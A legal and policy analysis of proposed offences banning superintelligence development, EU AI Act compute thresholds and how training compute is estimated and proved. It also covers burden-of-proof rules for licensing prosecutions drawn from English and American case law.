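Clause 7 creates one offence of intent and one of recklessness. A person commits the first by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Under clause 7(2), these activities include work designed to materially improve an "ASI precursor skill", an ability that the drafters regard as a sign of approaching superintelligence. Clause 5 lists four such skills: hacking, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The system must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction.

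Read literally, this definition makes the intent offence very broad. A security company might train an AI agent to break into computer networks by itself, so that its clients can find their weaknesses before criminals do. The company would have deliberately set out to improve a listed skill, and may be guilty even if nobody there has ever thought about superintelligence. Under clause 7(3), it is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or was an adjunct to other research.

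The recklessness offence covers developers that did not aim to build superintelligence but took too great a risk of producing it. Clause 8(1) requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The person must also have failed to give the risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

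The first of these elements would be very hard to prove directly, since specialists disagree about how superintelligence might arise. Clause 8(2) therefore presumes a substantial risk if the activities resulted in, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a listed skill. Suppose a developer trains a general model, and its success rate at hacking test networks unaided rises from 20% to 55%. The prosecutor can prove the increase with the developer's own records and need not show how hacking ability leads to superintelligence.

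It is unclear whether the developer may then argue that the risk was small. Clause 8(3) allows for "evidence to the contrary", but clause 8(2) contains no such words, so a literal reading makes the presumption conclusive. A British court might allow a rebuttal anyway because of the presumption of innocence. The drafters could settle this by adding the same words to clause 8(2).

The meaning of "material" is also uncertain. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if a relevant expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but that definition applies only to clause 13. Even if a court used it for clause 8, the court would need a baseline. If the baseline is the untrained model, which cannot hack anything, almost any capable model improves materially during training. Comparing the model with the developer's previous one would cover fewer cases. Comparing it with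 the best model on the market would cover fewer still, and would exclude a small company that was only catching up.

Clause 8(3) makes the defendant's state of mind easier to prove. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions under clause 13, and failure to take them would establish reckless disregard unless there was evidence to the contrary. The failure must have occurred at the time of the alleged offence and have a material connection with the risk, so submitting a form late would probably not count.

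This wording appears to put a burden of production on the developer, not a burden of persuasion. If the developer in the example had skipped a required data filter, it could present evidence that it used another method that worked just as well. The prosecutor would then have to prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt. If the developer presented no such evidence, the missing filter would be enough to establish recklessness.

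Under clause 8(4), the court also considers factors such as how foreseeable the risk was and whether the developer ignored warnings or test results. Extra precautions count if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence from being developed, but not if they were meant to manage one afterwards. A heavily guarded data centre would therefore be little help to the defence. Frequent testing could help either side, because reassuring results suggest that the developer could not have foreseen the risk, while bad results that it ignored support the prosecution. Refusing to test would be a poor defence, because a reasonable person with a large laboratory's resources would presumably have tested.

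### Precautions and automated research

Clause 13 contains the offence that would be easiest to apply. The Home Secretary must make regulations on the precautions that developers take to avoid material improvements in the listed skills. The regulations must cover training methods that do not reward those skills and the filtering of training data. They must also cover abilities that could carry over into the listed skills, as general programming ability might into hacking. A developer that fails to comply without reasonable excuse commits an offence, even if its model never improves at anything on the list. The draft does not specify who must prove the excuse.

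Before these rules take effect, the Home Secretary must give Parliament an assessment of which dangers the precautions address, how each precaution reduces them, and why the whole set is adequate but no wider than necessary. The assessment must be reviewed at least every six months. At trial, the prosecutor would not have to persuade a jury that data filtering makes superintelligence less likely, because the government would already have made that argument to Parliament.

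Clause 14 forbids intentional work on an "ASI precursor accelerant", a technical goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Clause 6 requires the Home Secretary to include automated AI research among these accelerants. This is research in which AI systems do a substantial part of AI research and development with material autonomy. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

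A developer could defend itself with dated records of human approval. It is less certain how careful that approval must be. For the listed skills, clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no similar wording. A company might therefore stay within the law even if its engineer approved fifty experimental designs in a minute.

| Offence in the May draft | What the prosecutor must prove | What the prosecutor need not prove |
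|---|---|---|
| Clause 7, intent | Intentional work designed to develop or facilitate superintelligence, which includes work designed to improve a listed skill materially | That the work succeeded |
| Clause 7, recklessness | A substantial risk, which the court may have to presume, and an unreasonable response to it | That the developer wanted superintelligence |
| Clause 9 | Intentional deployment or operation of a system that meets the definition | That the system has already done damage |
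| Clause 13 | Failure to take a prescribed precaution | That any skill improved |
| Clause 14 | Intentional work on automated AI research or another listed accelerant | That superintelligence was close |

To support these offences, clause 12 of the draft requires large suppliers of computing to keep registers of their customers. Clause 22 gives individuals a defence if they can show, among other things, that they took all reasonable steps to avoid prohibited work.

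### Can a ban apply to a system that nobody has built?

A common objection to banning superintelligence is that no court can apply a definition based on future capability. There is no system to measure before training, and by the time a court might be able to measure one, the ban has failed to prevent it. Developers also need to know in advance whether a project is criminal, and official statements would give them little guidance. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister, Baroness Lloyd, telling the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, although she thought the government must take the possibility seriously. Two months later, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the Lords heard that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable.

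Criminal law already covers attempts and conspiracies, so a court can convict people of plotting to build a bomb they never finished. The court can recognise buying explosives as a step towards a bomb because people know roughly how bombs work. Steps towards superintelligence would be harder to recognise, because nobody knows how to build it and a training run intended to produce it might look the same as a run for an ordinary commercial model.

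The drafters propose regulating precursors, such as computing capacity, the listed skills and automated research. All of these exist now, so the authority can look for them without waiting for a superintelligence. Some precursors are easier to test for than others. A laboratory can test hacking on isolated networks, but it cannot ethically test whether a model would talk real people into seriously harming themselves. Evidence of manipulation would therefore have to come from simulations or from people whom a model had already harmed.

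The approach also leaves part of the timing problem unsolved. A developer often learns how much training has improved a model's skill only after the training is done. It can test saved copies of the model along the way, but the presumption in clause 8(2) depends on a result that the developer could not know at the start. The precautions in clause 13 avoid this difficulty because a developer can read the regulations before it begins and keep records to show that it followed them.

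Regulating precursors does not establish that they lead to superintelligence. Clause 5 obliges the Home Secretary to list the four skills, so a defendant could not easily win an acquittal by arguing that a better hacking tool brings superintelligence no closer. Parliament would have decided that question for every case. If it was wrong, the law would punish useful work unrelated to superintelligence, which would be the complaint of the security company in the earlier example. ControlAI could reply that the same agent would be dangerous in other hands, but that is a reason to license hacking tools, and its bill does not provide for licences.

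The draft is more lenient towards a developer that improves a listed skill by accident. If a model became much better at hacking even though its developer took every prescribed precaution, clause 8(2) would presume a substantial risk, but the prosecutor would have no breach to rely on under clause 8(3) and would still have to prove that the developer responded unreasonably. Clause 23 would also create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of a charge did not stop people from disclosing accidental results. To benefit, the developer would have to show that it had taken the prescribed measures. Its position would be much weaker if it saw the results and carried on training, because it would have gone ahead despite a warning in its own records.

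## Proving that a training run is covered

A developer needs neither a registration nor a licence for a training run that the law does not cover, so a dispute under either regime starts with whether the run is covered. Coverage can also determine what an authority may investigate. If the authority can demand records only from developers of covered models, it may need those records to prove that a model is covered.

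A numerical trigger makes coverage easier to prove because a court can add up calculations without deciding whether a model is dangerous. Developers can also apply it to themselves. When the European Commission chose computation as its main sign that a model is general-purpose, a spokesperson called the test fairly straightforward for companies, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The test is much harder to apply for an outsider who knows how many chips a data centre has but cannot see its logs.

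### The European presumption and how to rebut it

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Proving this directly would require comparing the model with its leading rivals across many tasks. The Act avoids that comparison by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* still contained this presumption in July 2026.

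The presumption covers only the inference from computation to capability. If a company never files a notice, the Commission probably has to prove how much computation the run used before it can rely on the presumption.

A company that does file a notice supplies this proof itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer's notice should give it to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and explain the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep monitoring the total. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

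When it files, a developer can try to rebut the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk, but it has to produce the evidence. This may include benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts based on smaller runs. The European Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer is expected to demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, so it seems to bear the burden of persuasion as well as production. If so, evenly balanced evidence would leave the model classified as a systemic risk.

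A company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and scores far below the market leaders on every major benchmark would have a reasonable case for exemption. The run barely passed the threshold, and the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A company with a leading model could not avoid classification by citing its excellent safety filters, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for exemption. The Commission can reverse an exemption if the facts change substantially or the developer's information turns out to be misleading.

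### Two ways to estimate training computation

The guidelines let developers choose their method and describe two. One starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens, the small pieces of text the model learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The formula gives that total for the model's 405 billion parameters and roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

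This approximation suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them at a time, so inserting the full number of parameters would overstate the computation. The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *U* × *L*

*N* is the number of chips, *H* is the peak speed of each chip, *U* is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice) and *L* is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is below 100% because the chips spend some time waiting for data and for one another.

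Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At full speed, the chips could perform about 2.56 × 10^25 operations in that time. The run would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 39% utilisation, so it would be below the threshold at 30% (7.7 × 10^24 FLOP) and above it at 50% (1.28 × 10^25 FLOP).

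An investigator might learn the number of chips from purchase records and the length of the run from the owner of the data centre. Without the utilisation, meaning the share of the chips' peak capacity that the run used, the investigator cannot tell whether the run crossed the compute threshold. The party with the burden of proof would then lose, unless the law requires the developer to keep logs that settle the question.

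A tribunal might try to fill the gap with probabilities. If it treated every utilisation between 30% and 50% as equally likely, the chance that the run passed the threshold would be about 55%. That might narrowly satisfy the civil standard, although courts are wary of relying on statistics alone. It would fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A duty to keep logs needs a consequence for losing them. A legislature could presume 50% utilisation, the figure in the Commission's sample calculations, unless the developer proved that it was lower. The run in the example would then count as 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP until the developer produced its logs. Under the European guidelines, developers should document their assumptions and uncertainties, but the guidelines contain no such presumption.

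The logs should also show the number format. The speed used above is for 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. With 8-bit numbers, the run would pass the threshold even at 30% utilisation.

An honest estimate can also put a training run on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. With that margin, the true total could be on either side of the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

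These difficulties matter only for runs near the threshold. With 50,000 chips instead of 5,000, the same run would pass the threshold at any utilisation above 4%, and the developer would have little to dispute. A threshold well below the frontier therefore makes it easy to prove that the largest runs are covered, but it also covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

### What a single total counts poorly

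Compute thresholds date from a time when nearly all training computation went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts pre-training's share in that period at roughly 99%. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later stages took 10% to 20% of the total. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

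OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used this method to reason at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models of this kind also do better when they have longer to think about a question, and a measure of training compute doesn't include the computation used for that thinking.

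The European Commission's guidelines count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning that updates the model. They also treat later work on the model by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A model that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training would therefore cross the European threshold if its developer added 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later.

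| Computation | Does it count towards the European total? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
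| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what staff learn from them | No |

Whether a computing job counts toward a training run depends on its purpose. From outside, a cluster generating private training data may look the same as a cluster testing a finished model, but only the first job counts. An authority would need the developer's own records of what each job was for.

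The list of exclusions does not mention failed runs. If a fault forces a developer to return to a saved copy and repeat a week of training, the hardware method counts both weeks, while the token method counts one unless the developer adds the repeated tokens. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether such work should count twice. They worry that companies will exploit ambiguities like this to stay just below a threshold, and that regulators will respond with expensive audits that barely improve safety.

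Distillation, which trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger parent, leaves a bigger gap. Suppose one company trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and another distils a student from it with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student stays below the European threshold however much of the parent's ability it acquires. If one company trained both, the Commission might treat the student as later development of the parent, because the Commission defines "model" broadly, but this is unclear from the guidelines. The Commission can still designate the student as a systemic risk, but it would have to justify the decision without the presumption.

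Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design and trains the next model below the threshold. A law could treat the second model as covered because a covered model helped produce it. Someone would then have to prove how much of the discovery came from the model rather than the staff.

### Modified models and divided runs

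When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modifier takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The much stricter American pause bill would forbid any fine-tuning of a covered system.

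The modifier needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model, which the original developer may never have published. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the modifier used 10^25. The modifier used a sixth of the original compute, which is below the guideline of one third. If it cannot find or estimate the original total, the European Commission instead applies a third of the general threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same modifier exceeds. Lack of evidence therefore counts against the modifier, which gives it a reason to obtain the figure before it starts.

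The one-third rule is weaker against a series of small changes. If three unconnected companies each add 30% of the original computation, none of them exceeds the guideline, although together they nearly double the total. The Commission could instead apply its underlying test of significant change, but it would have to show which company's work made the change significant. It also has to establish who is acting for whom, because work done on the original developer's behalf counts as the developer's own. Control of the weights is one important factor in deciding this.

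The Commission counts computation by model, so dividing a run between data centres does not reduce the total. If three sites each contribute 4 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But each site's owner sees only a run well below the threshold, so even with reports from computing suppliers, an authority would have to show that the three jobs trained the same model.

Dividing the work between companies also raises the question of who is responsible. A company that has another firm train a model and then releases it under its own name is the provider, the Act's term for the firm that owes the duties. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. If the members train separate models and merge the weights, all of the training counts. Proving that the weights were merged requires development records or a technical comparison of the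 models, and each member may hold only its own part of the evidence.

### Triggers based on capability or on the company

A capability trigger applies the law to a model based on what it can do, however little computation its training took. It would cover the distilled student model in the earlier example, and the proposed definitions of superintelligence are triggers of this kind. To prove that a model meets one, an authority needs test results or enough access to run its own tests. The developer controls both, at least until it releases the model. The European Commission can demand access in some cases, but an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex requires its decision to specify the technical means, conditions and time limit.

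The developer may also have a reason not to create the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer is better off not looking for one. They add that such abilities are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Requiring developers to run prescribed tests would reduce this incentive, but the requirement would still need a trigger, most likely the amount of computation used or the size of the company.

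Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative figure, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The evidence is accounts, budgets, payrolls and invoices. The company holds most of it, but auditors, tax authorities, banks and suppliers also hold parts, so a false spending figure is harder to maintain than a false utilisation rate. The authority also does not have to prove anything about a particular run.

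Companies could still dispute whether some of their spending counts. The sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models. A large technology company could argue that much of its budget went on advertising systems or specialised tools, and the authority would have to examine what each project was for. A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and company law already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

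The spending trigger misses small companies with dangerous models, as its proponents acknowledge. The training run in the worked case took 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $22 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A company could repeat that run every month for a year and still spend far less than $1 billion on computing.

| Trigger | Main evidence | Who holds it | Likely dispute |
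|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Chip logs, token counts, the purpose of each job | The developer, with partial records at the data centre | Utilisation, and which work counts |
| Capability | Test results and access to the model | The developer, until release | Whether the tests measure the ability in question |
| Company | Accounts, budgets and ownership records | The company, its auditors, tax authorities and suppliers | Which spending counts, and which companies belong together |

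A company trigger probably needs revising less often than a compute threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, though it had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would require a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until then, a developer with an unremarkable model above 10^25 FLOP has to file and argue that it should be exempt.

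When a law combines triggers, its wording determines how much the authority has to prove. New York's law applies only if a developer meets both a computation test and a revenue test, so the authority must prove both. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would cover a developer after a single run that used more than 10^26 FLOP or cost at least $100 million in computing. Under that version, invoices could establish coverage even if the developer had lost its chip logs.

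## Proving in court that a developer held a licence

Once a prosecutor has shown that a law covers a training run, the developer's simplest defence is that it had a licence. No frontier developer appears to have faced trial for lacking one, but English and American courts have long tried similar charges over alcohol, trees, waste and drugs. In both countries the defendant usually has to raise the licence as a defence, but the two systems differ over how much the defendant must then prove.

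### The English rule

In October 1972, police with a warrant entered a house in Brixton, south London, and found about 70 people in a basement fitted out as a bar. The leaseholder, Errington Edwards, was sentenced to six months in prison for selling alcohol without a licence. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Edwards* (1974), the prosecution called no evidence that he lacked a licence, and prosecutors in London had not done so in such cases for many years. His lawyer argued that the police could easily have checked, because the law required a public register of every licence in the district.

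The court dismissed the appeal. In the ruling, quoted in the case summary *Regina v Edwards*, Lord Justice Lawton held that when a statute forbids an act without a licence, the defendant must prove that he was entitled to do it. This reverse burden is a burden of persuasion, but the defendant need only show that the licence more likely than not existed. The prosecution need not present even preliminary evidence that there was no licence. The rule applies even if the police could have checked whether there was one.

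Magistrates' courts, which try less serious offences, apply the same rule under section 101 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980. *Onus of proving exceptions, etc* (2020), the official text of that section, requires the defendant to prove any exception, exemption or excuse he relies on, wherever it appears in the statute. *Edwards* extended the rule to jury trials, where a serious offence under a frontier AI law would probably be tried.

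The rule does not cover everything that a statute words as an exception. In *R v Hunt* (1987), police had found white powder containing morphine at the defendant's home. Possession was lawful if the powder contained no more than 0.2% morphine, and the prosecution offered no evidence of the proportion. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction because the proportion was part of the offence itself. Lord Griffiths advised that if a statute's wording is unclear, a court should consider how hard each side would find it to prove the point. He noted that the courts had put the burden on defendants only where they could easily discharge it. The High Court quoted his advice in *Grundy & Co Excavations Ltd v Halton Division Magistrates Court* (2003), a case about tree felling.

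Under a law against unlicensed training above 10^25 FLOP, the prosecutor would have to prove the size of the run, as with the proportion of morphine. The licence would probably fall under the *Edwards* rule, but the law's wording could still cause an argument. In a 1990 case about a protected tree, summarised in Estates Gazette, the court listed the lack of permission among the elements of the offence. A legislature could prevent the argument by stating who must prove whether the developer held a licence.

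### What a public register changes

Courts usually give two reasons for making the defendant prove that it held a licence. The defendant can easily produce the licence, and the prosecutor would struggle to prove that none existed.

When the only question is whether a licence existed, the ease of producing it is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. A frontier developer would know its licence number and would probably show investigators the document long before a trial. A court would wrongly convict a licensed developer only if the developer had lost its paperwork and the official record was also wrong.

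The more places a prosecutor has to search, the harder it is to prove that a developer had no licence. A public register removes most of this difficulty if one national authority issues every licence. An official can search the register and sign a certificate that the company held no licence on the dates of the training run. In *Grundy*, the High Court thought it arguable that the Forestry Commission should prove the absence of a felling licence, because the Commission issues the licences. A public register also lets a data centre or an employee check a developer's licence before helping with the work.

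Exemptions are still hard to disprove, because a register lists licences and not the reasons why someone might not need one. The defendants in *Grundy* admitted felling 86 trees in Cheshire, and nobody had applied for a licence. The Forestry Act exempts small trees, fruit trees, trees in gardens and churchyards, dangerous trees and trees in the way of approved building work, among others. The court thought the Forestry Commission could not possibly rule out every exemption in advance.

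A frontier AI law might similarly exempt academic research or work for the armed forces. It could reasonably make a developer name the exemption and produce some evidence for it, since the prosecutor could otherwise spend weeks disproving exemptions that nobody had claimed. Making the developer also persuade the court that the exemption applies needs more justification. The judges in *Grundy* justified this burden by pointing out that the Commission often cannot tell how big a tree was after someone has felled and removed it. If a developer keeps the logs and saved copies of the model from a training run, a prosecutor who can obtain them is in a better position than the Commission.

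A register may also fail to show which developers are licensed. The licence might be in the name of a subsidiary that employs none of the engineers, or the authority might leave secret government projects out of the public version. The developer can explain such a discrepancy more quickly than a prosecutor can discover it.

### Holding a licence and staying within it

A register can show that a developer had a licence, but not that the developer complied with its terms. English judges have treated compliance differently from the existence of a licence, and they have not fully agreed about compliance.

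In *The Environment Agency v ME Foley (Contractors) Ltd* (2002), a High Court case, the agency had prosecuted a haulier for delivering soil to a landfill site in Cardiff. The site was licensed for ordinary waste but needed prior written approval to take soil with more than 10% calcium hydroxide. The agency argued that once it had proved a delivery of waste, the haulier had to prove that the soil was clean.

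The judges required the agency to prove that the soil was contaminated and the haulier to prove any written approval. They thought an innocent haulier might find it hard to establish what each lorry contained. Documents that could help the haulier ought also to be available to the prosecution. If documents were missing, the agency would still have to prove its case, although the haulier might have to answer separately for failing to keep them.

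A year later, in *Grundy*, the High Court considered a hypothetical felling licence limited to trees marked with pink dots. After the felling, the Commission could hardly prove which trees had carried dots, but the contractor would know. The court's provisional view was therefore that the contractor would have to prove it had kept to the licence. It did not need to decide the point, because the defendants had no licence at all. *Foley* is the stronger authority because its ruling decided the case, but it concerned a different statute, and the judges in both cases insisted that who bears the burden depends on the statute.

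The division in *Foley* would suit a frontier AI licence. Suppose a licence allows a run of up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer needs the authority's written approval to raise that limit. The prosecutor would prove that the run exceeded 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would produce the approval. This division would work only if the developer had to keep its logs and the authority had the power to obtain them. If it could not obtain them, the authority would be in the same position as the Forestry Commission with its pink dots, and a court would have a stronger reason to put the burden on the developer.

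### The American rule for controlled drugs

American federal drug law makes it a crime to distribute controlled drugs "except as authorized". Under section 885 of title 21 of the US Code (govinfo, *Burden of proof; liabilities*), the government need not disprove an exemption in its charge or at trial. The person claiming the exemption has "the burden of going forward with the evidence", also called the burden of production. Without proof of registration, a person is presumed not to be registered. A dealer who presents no evidence of registration therefore loses on that point, much as Edwards did.

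The law becomes more favourable to the defendant after that. Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn were doctors with undisputed licences to prescribe controlled drugs, and the dispute was over whether they had stayed within those licences. A prescription is authorised only if the doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice, and juries found that both men had gone beyond this. Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years and Kahn to 25, according to the full opinion on FindLaw.

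In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the US Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings against two doctors prosecuted over their prescriptions and sent the cases back. It held that once a defendant produces evidence of authorisation, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew he was acting without authorisation or intended to do so. The statute applies to people who act "knowingly or intentionally", and the Court read those words as covering the lack of authorisation. It did so because authorisation separates ordinary medicine from crime, the rule on valid prescriptions is vague, and the penalties are heavy. It also feared that under a looser test, doctors would be punished for conduct that was lawful but close to the legal limit.

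The government had proposed convicting doctors who made no objectively reasonable effort to follow professional standards. It warned that dishonest doctors would otherwise claim to hold eccentric views of what they were allowed to prescribe. The Court rejected the proposal, though a jury may still infer that a doctor never held a claimed belief if that belief is wildly unreasonable. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, suggested that the government should have to prove the lack of authorisation itself only to the ordinary civil standard.

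If Congress used the same words in a frontier AI statute, a developer that honestly misunderstood its licence would have a defence. The defence would be most useful where a condition was vague. A company told to maintain "appropriate security" could plausibly say it thought its security was appropriate, but one told to let no more than 30 people copy the weights would find it harder to explain why 45 had done so. *Ruan* interprets only one statute, so Congress could instead choose a different mental element, such as recklessness, or rely on civil penalties.

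### One prosecution under three rules

A hypothetical law makes it an offence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a licence or in breach of one. A company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days and accepts that the law covers the run. Its licence, if it has one, lets 30 named employees copy the weights and requires a log of every copy.

The law could allocate the burden of proof in three ways. It could make the state prove either that the company had no licence or that it breached the licence conditions. It could make the company produce the licence and leave the state to prove any breach. Or it could make the company both produce the licence and prove, on the civil standard, that it kept to the conditions.

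| Evidence at trial | State proves no licence or a breach | Company produces the licence | Company also proves compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register shows no licence | Conviction | Conviction | Conviction |
| Neither side presents evidence about a licence | Acquittal | Conviction | Conviction |
| There is a licence, and complete logs show compliance | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| There is a licence, but the log has a nine-day gap and the other evidence is mixed | Acquittal | Acquittal | Possible conviction |
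| There is a licence, and the logs clearly show a breach | Conviction | Conviction | Conviction |

Requiring the company to produce its licence changes the verdict only when neither side presents evidence about one. Without that requirement, the company would be acquitted. If there is a public register, a competent prosecutor would avoid that acquittal by taking a few minutes to get a certificate showing that no licence is recorded.

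Making the company prove compliance matters much more than making it prove that it held a licence, because its log can have gaps. Suppose a software update switched off the logging for nine days. A former contractor with a grievance against the company testifies that he saw the weights on an outside server during that time. The head of security testifies that nobody outside the team had access. If the court puts the probability of a breach at 55%, the state has not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the company is acquitted. If the company has to prove that it more likely than not complied, the court convicts it, because the probability of compliance is only 45%.

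If we treat proof beyond reasonable doubt as a 95% probability, the two rules give different results whenever the probability of a breach is between 50% and 95%. Some companies in that range will have deleted incriminating logs, and others will have lost logs by accident during a software update.

A separate offence of failing to keep the log could cover both careless companies and those that deliberately delete records, without assuming that either let the weights out. A gap in the log would be the evidence, and the law could punish deliberate deletion more severely than carelessness. The penalty for deletion would have to be heavy enough that a company with something to hide would not choose to delete its records.

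Under existing law, the outcome of the prosecution with the missing log would depend on which case the court followed and how the statute was worded. A court that followed *Foley* would probably acquit, while one that adopted the provisional view in *Grundy* would convict. Under a statute worded like the one in *Ruan*, the company would be acquitted, and might be acquitted even when the logs clearly showed a breach, if its staff had honestly misread the condition.

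### The limits set by the presumption of innocence

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to presume people innocent until the state proves them guilty. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British courts must, as far as possible, interpret statutes in line with the Convention. They can therefore "read down" a reverse burden, which means treating a defendant's duty to prove something as a duty only to produce evidence of it. Once the defendant produces that evidence, the prosecutor must disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

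In *R v Lambert* (2001), police arrested Lambert with cocaine in a bag, and he said he did not know the bag contained drugs. The trial judge told the jury that Lambert had to prove this, and he received a seven-year sentence, according to the summary *R. v. Lambert* (2001). In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn objected that a jury could have to convict someone of an offence punishable by life imprisonment while thinking it reasonably possible that he had been duped. The Lords concluded that the statute should require only evidence of ignorance. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*, this conclusion was not strictly binding, because most of the judges held that the Human Rights Act did not apply to events before it took effect. Lambert's appeal therefore failed.

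In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the Lords considered two reverse burdens together and reached opposite results, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004). A person in charge of a car after drinking too much had to prove that there was no likelihood of driving while still over the limit. The Lords let that burden stand, partly because drivers know their own plans best. The other defendant was charged with belonging to a banned terrorist organisation. His defence was that the group was not banned when he joined and that he had taken no part in it since the ban, and the Lords required him only to produce evidence of this. The offence could cover someone who had joined abroad, or as a youngster, without doing anything blameworthy. Lord Bingham added that terrorist organisations do not keep minutes or records that a member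 could use to prove he had been inactive.

| What the defendant wants to establish | Penalty at the time | What the defendant must do |
|---|---|---|
| He had an alcohol licence (*Edwards*) | Prison; Edwards got six months | Prove it |
| The felling was exempt from licensing (*Grundy*) | Fine only | Prove it |
| He was not likely to drive while over the limit (*Sheldrake*) | Up to three months | Prove it |
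| He took no part in a banned group after the ban (*Sheldrake*) | Up to ten years | Produce evidence |
| He did not know that he was carrying drugs (*Lambert*) | Up to life | Produce evidence |

The severity of the penalty matters because a reverse burden lets a court convict someone who may well be innocent. A mistaken fine does limited harm, but a reverse burden would need a very strong justification if the offence carried a life sentence. In *Grundy*, the High Court upheld the burden partly because the offence was punishable only by a fine and brought little disgrace. The court still required the Commission to show that the burden was necessary, not merely reasonable.

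The penalty is only one factor in whether the law can require a defendant to prove that they held a licence. In its earlier decision in *Lambert*, the Court of Appeal took the view, as reported by Law Gazette, that it is fairer to ask a defendant to prove a special exception than to disprove an essential part of the offence. Lord Steyn also excluded the licensing cases from his criticism of reverse burdens. A frontier AI law could therefore probably make a developer prove that it held a licence, even if the offence carried a prison sentence. It would be riskier to make a person facing many years in prison prove compliance with every licence condition.

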